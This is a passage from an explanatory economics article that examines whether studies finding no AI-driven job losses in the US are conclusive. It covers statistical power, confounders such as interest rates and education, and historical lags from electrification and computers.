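a fall of just under 4%. The interval extends to a fall of 4.8%. In the Budget Lab comparison, a q of 0.39 corresponds to the lower end of the interval, −0.050. Scaling down to 0.36 gives about −0.046, a fall of 4.5%, while the interval extends to 4.9%. For every million jobs in exposed occupations, that is up to 49,000 fewer than if they had kept pace with less exposed ones.

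However, a job loss that the data cannot rule out is not necessarily likely. Both estimates are slightly above zero, so they fit no effect better than full conversion. The width of the Budget Lab interval implies a standard error of about 0.032. The table uses this figure to show how the comparison would perform if employers had converted different amounts of the saved time into job cuts. The last column shows how many times more probable the actual estimate would be if AI had had no effect than if employers had converted that amount.

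| Job cuts as a share of the time saved | Relative fall in exposed jobs | Chance of a significant result | Evidence for no effect over this fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.3% | 11% | 1.7 to 1 |
| All (full conversion) | 4.5% | 30% | 5 to 1 |
| Twice | 8.7% | 81% | about 180 to 1 |

Someone who began with even odds between full conversion and no effect should now give full conversion a probability of about 17%. The same calculation for Chandar's comparison gives odds against full conversion of between 3 to 1 and 4 to 1. The two odds can't be multiplied, because both comparisons use the same survey over overlapping periods. If employers had converted only half the savings, the data would barely favour either side.

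These null results are strong evidence against job cuts twice as large as the reported time savings, but they don't prove that AI has eliminated almost no jobs.

Meng and Chen also used a separate government survey of employers, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, to compare growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025, controlling for wages and broad occupational group. This null result is weaker than the other two because the interval included job losses 1.5 to 1.8 times as large as full conversion would cause. It also depends on the control for broad group. Without it, employment fell significantly more in more exposed occupations, though a smaller, statistically insignificant decline had appeared between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT.

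### Weak points in the calibration

The most important assumption is that AI hours are proportional to exposure, so that workers in an occupation with twice the exposure score spend twice as large a share of their time using AI. When Meng and Chen compared exposure with reported AI hours across 22 broad occupational groups, they found a much flatter relationship. The slope was 0.23 (interval −0.09 to 0.56), whereas exact proportionality would give a slope of 1.

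A flatter slope makes the null results less informative. If less exposed workers also use AI a lot, full conversion would reduce employment in both groups, and the difference between them would be small. With a slope of 0.23, the relative fall in the Budget Lab comparison would be about 1% instead of 4.5%. The chance of a significant result would be about 6%, barely above the 5% expected if AI had no effect. Meng and Chen warn that averages for 22 groups may not reflect the pattern across individual occupations, so 0.23 can't simply replace the slope of 1 used in the main calculation. Still, that calculation may overstate the studies' ability to detect job losses.

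The model also uses one value of q for every occupation, though real responses probably differ. Cheaper software might raise demand for software enough for firms to hire more developers, but making customers' questions cheaper to answer may not lead customers to ask more of them. Meng and Chen cite work by Baird and colleagues (2026) that linked firms' adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, to more entry-level hiring. If q is positive in some occupations and negative in others, an average near zero could hide serious job losses.

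Some errors would instead make the calculation overstate job loss. When a displaced worker takes a job in a less exposed occupation, employment falls in the more exposed group and rises in the other, so the measured gap is larger than the number of jobs lost. The calculation also relies on the assumption that only AI widened the gap, which is a problem for every study of this kind.

Meng and Chen chose several parts of their method after they knew the results, such as which occupations to include and how to match old occupation codes to new ones. Researchers who do this can steer towards the answer they prefer, even unintentionally. Meng and Chen also report results for other selections of occupations, which change the two estimates by 0.005 or less, a small amount compared with the standard error of about 0.03. This is somewhat reassuring, but they don't report results for every choice they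 could have made.

The intervals can also be unreliable if they are based on too few simulations. Meng and Chen repeatedly drew occupations at random and recalculated the employment gap each time. The lower end of the interval is the value that only 2.5% of these results fall below, so with 499 draws it depends on the 12 or so lowest results. In an earlier calculation with that many draws, a variant of the Budget Lab comparison that removed the 2015–2019 trend appeared to exclude full conversion. When Meng and Chen raised the number of draws to 1,996,000, the variant's upper bound on q settled at 0.38, above the benchmark of 0.36, so it no longer excluded full conversion.

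The correction is right, but it changed the conclusion far more than it changed the evidence. Upper bounds of 0.35 and 0.38 reflect nearly the same data, though only a bound of 0.35 would have ruled out full conversion. Across the eight versions of the two comparisons, the upper bounds range from 0.37 to 0.56.

### What would change the verdict

If the Budget Lab estimate stayed the same, a standard error about 7% smaller would be enough to exclude full conversion. Chandar's comparison would need one about a fifth smaller. These reductions would be enough only because both estimates happen to be above zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting full conversion, a study would need a standard error of about 0.016 (0.046 / 2.8), half the present one.

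Halving a standard error normally takes four times as much data. Even that might not be enough here, because the uncertainty comes partly from differences between occupations. Employment in accounting and customer service can diverge for many reasons, and interviewing more accountants would not change that. Meng and Chen calculate that the standard error for the survey of employers would have to fall by 51% to 64%, with the estimate held fixed.

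Greater use of AI would also make job losses easier to detect. If workers saved twice as much time and employers converted all of it into job cuts, exposed occupations would lose nearly 9% of their jobs in relative terms. The current Budget Lab comparison would detect a loss of that size about four times in five.

Better data on AI hours could also change the verdict, but probably wouldn't make it more reassuring. The Budget Lab comparison could exclude full conversion only if AI hours rose with exposure at least 1.10 times as steeply as the proportional assumption implies, and Chandar's only if they rose at least 1.31 times as steeply. If all occupations lie on one straight line that adds up to the national total, the slope can't be steeper than the proportional assumption implies, because workers in the 379 occupations with no observed exposure would have to use AI for less than zero hours.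 Meng and Chen want the organisations that track employment to publish AI hours for each occupation, which would replace the assumption with a measurement.

### What the null results do exclude

The unemployment data provide good evidence against sudden mass layoffs. Massenkoff and McCrory, in their report for Anthropic, estimate that they could detect a change of about 1 percentage point, though they call this a ballpark figure. In the Great Recession of 2007–2009, US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%. A similar doubling among only the most exposed workers would be three times the detectable change, so it should have shown up in the data. If employers had laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would have reached 43%.

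Meng and Chen's version of this comparison gives a relative rise of 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.58. Taken at face value, that interval excludes a rise of 0.6 points. But the same calculation gives a larger rise, 0.31 points, for late 2015 to early 2019, when generative AI could not have been the cause. A change of a few tenths of a point is therefore hard to attribute to AI, even where the survey is precise enough to measure it.

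Unemployment is much less sensitive to gradual job loss because people don't stay unemployed for long. In Meng and Chen's calculation, a quarter of lost jobs result in someone becoming unemployed, and 45% of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, by finding a job or giving up looking. Suppose exposed occupations lose one job in every thousand each month for 39 months, or 3.9% of their jobs in total. The number of extra unemployed people levels off at 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56 per thousand workers. This raises the unemployment rate by less than 0.06 percentage points, which is far too little to detect. So the studies might have missed a loss of this size, although they would have detected a doubling of unemployment.

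Studies of layoffs and job adverts leave similar gaps. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) used each occupation's exposure to AI to predict how many of its workers had adopted it. For each 10 percentage points of predicted adoption, their intervals exclude a fall in job adverts of more than about 8%. They also exclude a rise of more than 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers who become unemployed each month. The researchers write that these results rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. On average, workers in their survey put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%.

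But only about 1.1% of workers normally become unemployed each month, so the excluded rise is a third of the usual rate. If sustained for two years, it would mean about nine extra job losses for every hundred workers. This is less than people feared but would still be a serious shock. The result for job adverts also depends on which exposure score is used. Using Anthropic's score, Hartley and colleagues found a statistically significant 11% fall in adverts for each 10 points of predicted adoption. They trust this estimate less because firms under pressure to cut costs may adopt AI more, which would make AI look responsible for the cuts.

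The Danish data come closest to ruling out that employers cut paid work by as much time as chatbots saved. Chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their hours, while Humlum and Vestergaard rule out changes larger than 2% in users' recorded hours. The data therefore exclude a cut to users' own paid hours as large as the reported savings, but employers could still have cut a colleague's job instead.

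Meng and Chen's calculation for early-career jobs partly closes that gap. Chatbot use was about 35 percentage points higher where employers encouraged it. If the workers who used chatbots because of encouragement saved nearly 3% of their hours, as other users did, encouragement should have saved about 1% of all hours. The Danish interval allows a fall of up to a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of staff. If older staff kept their jobs, that is about 0.36% of all jobs at those workplaces. Employers could therefore have turned at most about a third of the saved time into early-career job cuts, or slightly over 40% if the difference in chatbot use was 30 points.

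The Danish limit is tighter partly because the researchers did not have to infer AI use from occupations, as the US comparisons did.

### Why surveys struggle with young workers

The Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month, but it includes so few young people in particular occupations that harm to them from AI is hard to detect. According to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers and 30 to 63 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 in any month. Estimated employment in such groups commonly swings by 20% or more from one month to the next.

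Chance alone could produce swings of this size. If a survey includes an average of 36 young developers a month and the number in the population stays the same, the monthly count will usually fall between 24 and 48, because the standard deviation of such a count is roughly the square root of its average, or 6. That spread covers almost the whole range that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. To detect a 20% fall in employment with 80% power, researchers would need about 390 young developers before the change and 390 after it. At 36 a month, that takes 11 months of interviews on each side. In practice it takes longer, because interviewers return to the same people for several months in a row, and repeated answers from one person add little new information.

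The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reduces this noise by averaging over 12 months. This makes the estimates steadier but slower to reflect changes. After a sudden fall in employment, the first month's average includes only a twelfth of the drop. The survey's response rate has also declined over the past decade, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026).

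Chandar produced one of the null results that Meng and Chen re-examined, and he also co-authored the study that found falling employment among young workers in payroll records. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) explains that the household survey had persuaded him that AI's overall effect was small, but he considered its evidence on young workers weak at best. He changed his mind about young workers after seeing the payroll records, which cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, but he still thought the overall effect was small.

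Sample size does not explain all of the disagreement. The American Community Survey is much larger than the monthly survey, though it is annual and its latest data are from 2024. It shows that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The interval runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points, which includes zero, so this is a null result. The payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. That is far outside the survey's interval, so the survey is precise enough to reject the payroll figure as an estimate for the whole country. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents may have distorted the comparison. Without the weights, the survey gap grows to 4.7 points.

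The two sources agree much better on office work. In professional, information and financial services, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 23 points in the payroll records and 21 points in the survey. In education, health and public administration, it fell behind by 7 points in the payroll records but grew 25 points faster in the survey. The survey's national null result is therefore an average that includes a large relative decline in the first group of industries and a large relative increase in the second.

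## Could other trends hide an effect of AI, or imitate one?

A larger survey could measure the fall in young people's employment more precisely, but it would not show whether AI caused it. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began its steepest interest rate rises in four decades. Technology companies were also ending a pandemic hiring boom at the time. Confounding trends like these can hide job losses that AI caused or make AI look responsible for losses that had other causes.

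### The payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their payroll study in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, and follows full-time workers at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 they started with).

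Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. This works as a rough placebo test, because a slump in demand for accounting should affect 40-year-old accountants as well as 24-year-old ones. The gap among young workers arose because employers hired fewer of them. Young people left their jobs at lower rates in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

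The pattern also fits what people use AI for. Young people's employment fell by about 10 points for each standard deviation increase in the share of Claude use that automates an occupation's tasks. This association weakens steadily with age. Use that assists workers is not associated with a significant decline in young people's employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's causal effect. They caution that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they control for education, and that it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys.

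### Was the decline already under way?

Several datasets suggest that conditions in occupations exposed to AI worsened too early for AI to be the original cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. This risk is normally much lower in exposed occupations. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after the release instead of rising faster.

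Insurance claims, like unemployment rates by occupation, miss most people who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. New graduates usually take a disproportionate share of jobs highly exposed to AI in their first few months. This was less true of the classes of 2021 and 2022 than of earlier classes, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. A placebo test on the least exposed tenth of jobs found no shortfall, but the researchers found a similar shortfall in well-paid jobs, so the problem was not specific to jobs exposed to AI.

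Iscenko and Curto Millet, two Google economists, found in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that job adverts for the most exposed fifth of occupations also peaked early, in March and April 2022. They doubt that employers could have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline then on record among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not release a corporate version of ChatGPT until August 2023. Late that year, fewer than 10% of large US firms in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

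Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that there was an earlier decline but argue that, if it had merely reversed the pandemic boom, it should have ended by late 2022. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. By November 2022 it had fallen roughly back to where it started, and it then fell another 17 points.

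That argument depends on where the decline would have stopped without AI. The relative fall averaged slightly over 5 points a year before ChatGPT and slightly under 5 afterwards, so on average it did not speed up. The earlier data are compatible with the decline continuing anyway, in which case older causes could account for the whole later fall, and with it stopping at the pre-pandemic level, which would leave 17 points to explain.

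The best evidence of a break at ChatGPT's release comes from US Census Bureau records. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) compares combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after the release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Hiring of young workers fell immediately after the release, and some measures of it fell abruptly even relative to older workers in the same industries. Tucker also found some shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic.

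A sudden drop in hiring is hard to explain as a continuation of a slow decline. But the drop came surprisingly early for AI to have replaced much work, so if AI caused it, employers must have cut hiring in anticipation of what AI would do. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

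In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records and controlled for changes in each firm's total employment. With that control, the relative decline in employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs became significant only in 2024, and they concluded that earlier declines were at least partly due to other factors. The later start fits the spread of AI at work better. But in their August 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they acknowledge that these firm-level estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

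The sceptics' timing argument also has limits. Frank and colleagues found little change in graduates' access to exposed jobs when ChatGPT was released, which counts against a sudden effect but much less against a gradual one. They stress that AI models improved continuously, so no single date separates the periods before and after AI. Their data on job starts also end in December 2024. One of their results looks worse for exposed jobs, because the extra starting pay associated with greater exposure fell by about 70% after the release.

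### A test for earlier trends can miss them

The earlier trend in the payroll data is too large to overlook. Smaller trends can undermine a null result more, because researchers may test for them, find nothing and assume the groups were moving in parallel. The econometrician Jonathan Roth examined this problem in *Pretest with Caution* (2022).

Suppose employment in exposed occupations was growing half a point a year faster than in other occupations, for reasons unrelated to AI. A placebo test covering the two years before ChatGPT, with a standard error of 1 point, would detect the resulting 1-point difference only 17% of the time. If the drift continued for four years after ChatGPT, it could cancel a real loss of 2 points. The study would then find no effect and pass its placebo test, and both results would be misleading. A drift in the opposite direction would create an apparent 2-point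 loss even if AI had no effect.

A placebo test needs a confidence interval as much as the main result does. If its estimate is zero over two years, plus or minus 2 points, a drift of 1 point a year is still possible. Over four years, that drift would add up to 4 points.

### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet's main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in job adverts in exposed occupations is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, just as those adverts peaked. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of those in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. Adverts for exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not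 have been the cause.

When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their analysis, unemployment risk in exposed occupations appeared to rise sharply after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond to interest rates differently from others, the remaining change after the release was not statistically significant.

This second result is itself a null, and the test may have had too little statistical power to detect an effect of AI. Interest rates were low in most of the years before 2022 and have been much higher since, so the months after ChatGPT's release are nearly the same months in which rates were high. If two explanatory variables have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error on each one's estimated effect is 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The test shows that interest rates can account for the pattern, but it doesn't rule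 out a contribution from AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. Their measure of sensitivity comes from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study to make nearly the opposite point, that interest rate shocks hit workers in easily automated tasks hardest. Both claims could be true if the tasks that older machines could automate differ from those that language models can do.

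The sensitivity measure is also an imperfect control. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that it relies on interest rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. It also does not measure young workers separately.

This disagreement also matters for null results, because the direction of the bias depends on which side is right. Suppose high interest rates destroy 3% of jobs in less exposed occupations and 1% in exposed ones, and AI destroys another 2% in exposed ones. Employment falls by 3% in both groups, so a comparison would find no effect of AI. If high rates instead destroy 3% of exposed jobs and 1% of the others, the same comparison would show exposed occupations losing 2 percentage points more, even though AI had destroyed no jobs.

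Tucker's estimate falls between the two positions. Tucker found that industries with high AI exposure are not particularly sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and that these changes might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment. A quarter of a 12% decline is 3 points, so at least 9 points remain for AI and other causes, such as remote work and changes in education.

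### Why a hiring freeze looks like a problem of the young

Interest rates could also explain why the young suffered most, because a fall in hiring shrinks the youngest group first. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year. By the end of the year there are no 22-year-olds left, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. Experienced workers are therefore a poor comparison group for a shock to hiring.

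Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes the difficulties of entry-level workers to a labour market in which employers hire and fire few people (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they find similar gaps among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

They also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Ageing weakens this argument, because a cut in hiring at age 22 takes years to affect employment at older ages. Suppose employers permanently cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by 20% in spring 2022. After a year, one of the four age groups from 22 to 25 is a fifth smaller, so total employment at those ages is down 5%. It is down 10% after two years, 15% after three and 20% after four. A single lasting cut in 2022 could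 therefore produce a gap that widened until spring 2026. If hiring had recovered when interest rates fell, however, the gap would have started to close.

### Education and remote work

The table shows how each control changes the payroll result in the study's regressions. It gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. The intervals are based on the standard errors that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

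| Control | Relative change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Controlling for education halves the estimate and makes it a null result at the usual 5% level. The new interval includes both zero and a fall of 18 points, so this result doesn't show that education explains the decline. Exposure and education overlap so much that the data can hardly separate their effects. No more than 35% of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations.

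Researchers also disagree about whether to control for education at all. If something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has damaged the job market for graduates, the control removes a bias. Frank and colleagues favour this reading because they found that graduates were struggling in well-paid jobs generally. But if AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, the control removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. They also find that among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment fell in those most exposed to AI and rose in those least exposed, which a weak graduate market alone would not explain.

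Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation because it can slow learning on the job, which, as SIEPR notes, makes young workers less valuable to employers. Accounting for remote work changes the payroll estimate only slightly, but Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that doing so weakened the association with AI much more in data from online profiles and job adverts. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the different data.

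### Firms choose whether to adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't avoids some of these problems, because both kinds of firm face the same interest rates. But firms don't adopt AI at random. Suppose employment would have grown by 5% at adopting firms without AI, while it grows by 2% at other firms. If AI reduces growth at the adopters by 3 points, employment grows by 2% in both groups and the comparison gives a null result. If firms instead adopt AI because they are under pressure to cut costs, as Hartley and colleagues suspected in their study of job adverts, the comparison overstates the jobs lost to AI.

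Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot compare adopters with other firms because ADP removes the firms' identities, so they grouped states by their use of Claude instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and by less in the states that use it least. An effect of AI would produce this pattern, but technology companies cluster in some of the same states. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in computer occupations rose after ChatGPT's release in California and Washington, but not in most states. The end of the technology hiring boom could have produced both patterns.

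Another approach is to compare the same industry in different states, as Johnston and Makridis (2026) do in a study described in Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. The oil and gas industry, for example, employs more programmers and marketers in Texas than in Oklahoma, so it is more exposed to AI there. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher. The design controls for trends that affect a whole state or a whole industry, but not for other reasons an industry might grow faster where it employs many programmers, such as having its headquarters there. Total employment can also rise while employers hire fewer young people, so this result doesn't contradict the payroll study.

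### AI can affect the comparison group too

Spillovers can exaggerate job losses as well as hide them. Suppose AI destroys no office jobs, but constructing data centres for AI raises employment in the building trades by 2%. Those trades are among the occupations least exposed to AI, so they belong to the comparison group. Office employment then appears to have fallen by about 2% relative to those trades, even though AI has only created jobs.

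Hiring could also shift between firms, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues name as a particular concern. The payroll sample contains mostly larger employers, and the main analysis follows only those that existed throughout the period. If these firms hire 10 fewer young analysts while new, smaller firms hire 10 more, the sample shows a loss even though the national total is unchanged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that check still leaves out employers that never use ADP.

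A comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations can't detect an effect that is the same in both. If uncertainty about AI leads employers to leave 2% of posts empty in every occupation, both groups lose equally and the estimated effect is zero. More data would only make that estimate more precise. The comparison would also miss gains shared equally, for instance if an AI investment boom raised spending and employment throughout the economy. To find such effects, researchers would have to compare whole economies, or compare one economy with an estimate of how it would have done without AI.

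### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation, and a group called RAISE US estimate that the US lacks 1.5 million white-collar jobs. They extended the growth path of 2005–2019 to the present. According to Irwin and Brown, that path leads to about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, even though the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that the path predicted but that did not happen.

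The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the projection starts at the end of 2019, lowering annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point shrinks the gap by more than 200,000 jobs, and lowering it by about 0.7 points eliminates the gap.

The gap is much larger in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which uses a different baseline, growth from 2015 to 2019. That growth averaged 1.9% a year in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Employment in those industries in early 2026 was about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that path. The two estimates appear to cover somewhat different sets of jobs, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

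Levanon reasonably argues against blaming the technology industry, since the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) adds that output in these industries kept growing while employment shrank, which fits a rise in productivity. Levanon also argues that a temporary shock would have produced a narrowing gap, whereas this one is widening. But the gap would also widen if the projection were too steep. If employment would have grown by 1.4% a year without AI, rather than the projected 1.9%, the gap would widen by about half a per cent of employment every year even if AI had no effect.

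Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed to the 1.5 million estimate, according to the paper that reports it. This makes the figure poor evidence of how many jobs AI has eliminated. But the reassuring studies make a similar assumption, that exposed and unexposed occupations would have grown equally without AI. If white-collar work would otherwise have grown faster, equal growth hides a loss of white-collar jobs.

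### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Job adverts can help distinguish a general hiring freeze from AI replacing junior work, because a freeze should reduce junior and senior adverts together. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel in the most exposed occupations up to August 2025, and Frank and colleagues report that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found the same. But Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts in industries with widespread AI use was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. If that difference grows, a general freeze will become a less convincing explanation.

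If a lasting cut in hiring in 2022 caused the payroll gap, the gap should stop widening about now, because the people employers didn't hire that year are passing 25. It should narrow if hiring recovers as interest rates fall. If it keeps widening through 2027, hiring in exposed occupations must have fallen again relative to other work, which a cause from 2022 could not explain. Even then, it would be hard to tell delayed effects of AI from other new shocks.

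Data on which firms and workers use AI would be the most useful addition. Frank and colleagues want records that link workers to their employers' adoption of AI, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues want frequent records of everyone's employment, with ages and occupations. Existing studies of adoption disagree. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that, from 2023, junior employment fell at US firms that advertised for generative AI specialists, relative to firms that did not. In Denmark, the early-career decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment in the US study had already begun to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022.

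Even with linked records, researchers would face the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI. They could reduce it by studying cases where the timing of adoption had little to do with a firm's prospects, such as when a software supplier adds AI to its product for some customers months before others. Comparing junior and senior staff in the same occupation at both sets of firms would then remove the effect of interest rates on the occupation as a whole. If the firms that got the software first also cut junior hiring first, neither interest rates nor the end of the pandemic boom would easily explain the difference.

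## How long could an effect take to show?

Even a comparison free of confounding trends could give a null result if researchers made it too early. In his Brookings essay, Kolko writes that any lasting effect of AI would probably take years to appear in data on employment, output or productivity, as happened with earlier technologies. If so, null results at this stage are unsurprising. But they would be just as unsurprising if AI were never going to have a large effect, so the case for a lag needs separate evidence.

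### Why effects can arrive late

A firm can buy access to a chatbot in minutes, but changing how its staff work takes much longer. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how this distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves 10 of them from serving customers to redesigning its procedures. Output falls by 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. The firm has produced a better way of working, but official statistics mostly don't count that as output. When the 10 employees return to serving customers and everyone works 15% faster, measured productivity rises to 15% above its starting level. On a graph, the dip and rise look roughly like a J. The paper estimates that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would put the level of US productivity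 at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

An effect that starts negative and turns positive has to cross zero. Researchers who measured productivity at that point would find no effect, however large their sample.

Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of such a dip in Denmark, where employers have spent heavily on training, integration and oversight without any visible change in pay or hours. But their data on firms' finances ended in 2022, so they could not check whether productivity had fallen. The same pattern of spending without results would also appear if the technology weren't very useful.

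A job may also change little until AI can do most of its tasks. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model this in *O-Ring Automation* (2025), where the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. Suppose a worker divides the day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend all day on the other and do it twice as well, which doubles the value of the output and makes the worker more valuable to the firm. But if the machine later takes over the other task too, the firm no longer needs the worker. Researchers who measured employment between these two steps would find no job loss, and the trend up to then would not indicate that one was coming.

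This argument is strongest for jobs that an employer cannot easily divide. But if ten people do similar work and demand for it doesn't grow, software that does half of each person's tasks would let five people do the rest. The employer could then cut staff long before AI could do the whole job.

Employers who need fewer people can often stop hiring before they lay anyone off. If 15% of a firm's staff leave each year, the firm can shrink by 10% in eight months by replacing none of them, or in 16 months by replacing half. Shrinking this way delays the effect on total employment by a year or two, but hiring falls immediately. The delay can explain why total employment has changed little while hiring of young people has dropped, but it can't explain a null result on hiring.

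### Electric motors

The best-known example of a long lag is the electrification of US factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. Yet in 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

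In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. Switching to individual motors often meant building a new factory, and owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to hurry. Productivity in US manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster between 1919 and 1929 than in the decade before. David found that growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of this acceleration.

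A researcher in 1900 would have found almost no effect of electricity on manufacturing productivity. That finding would have been correct at the time but a poor predictor of electricity's effect in the 1920s.

Economic historians disagree about how much to conclude from this. Alexander Field argued in 2003 that the fastest technological progress of the twentieth century came between 1929 and 1941, and traced it to many sources, including industrial research and new roads. On that view, the 1920s were less exceptional than David's account suggests. The economist Jack Triplett objected in 1999 to applying electricity's timetable to computers, because computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices. The timetable may fit chatbots even less well, since they run on computers that firms already own. Humlum and Vestergaard cite evidence that workers took up generative AI faster than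 any earlier technology.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in the US grew by about 1.5% a year between 1974 and 1994, and by about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that producing and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s.

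The length of this lag depends on when you start counting. The acceleration came about eight years after Solow's remark, but more than 40 years after businesses bought their first computers in the early 1950s.

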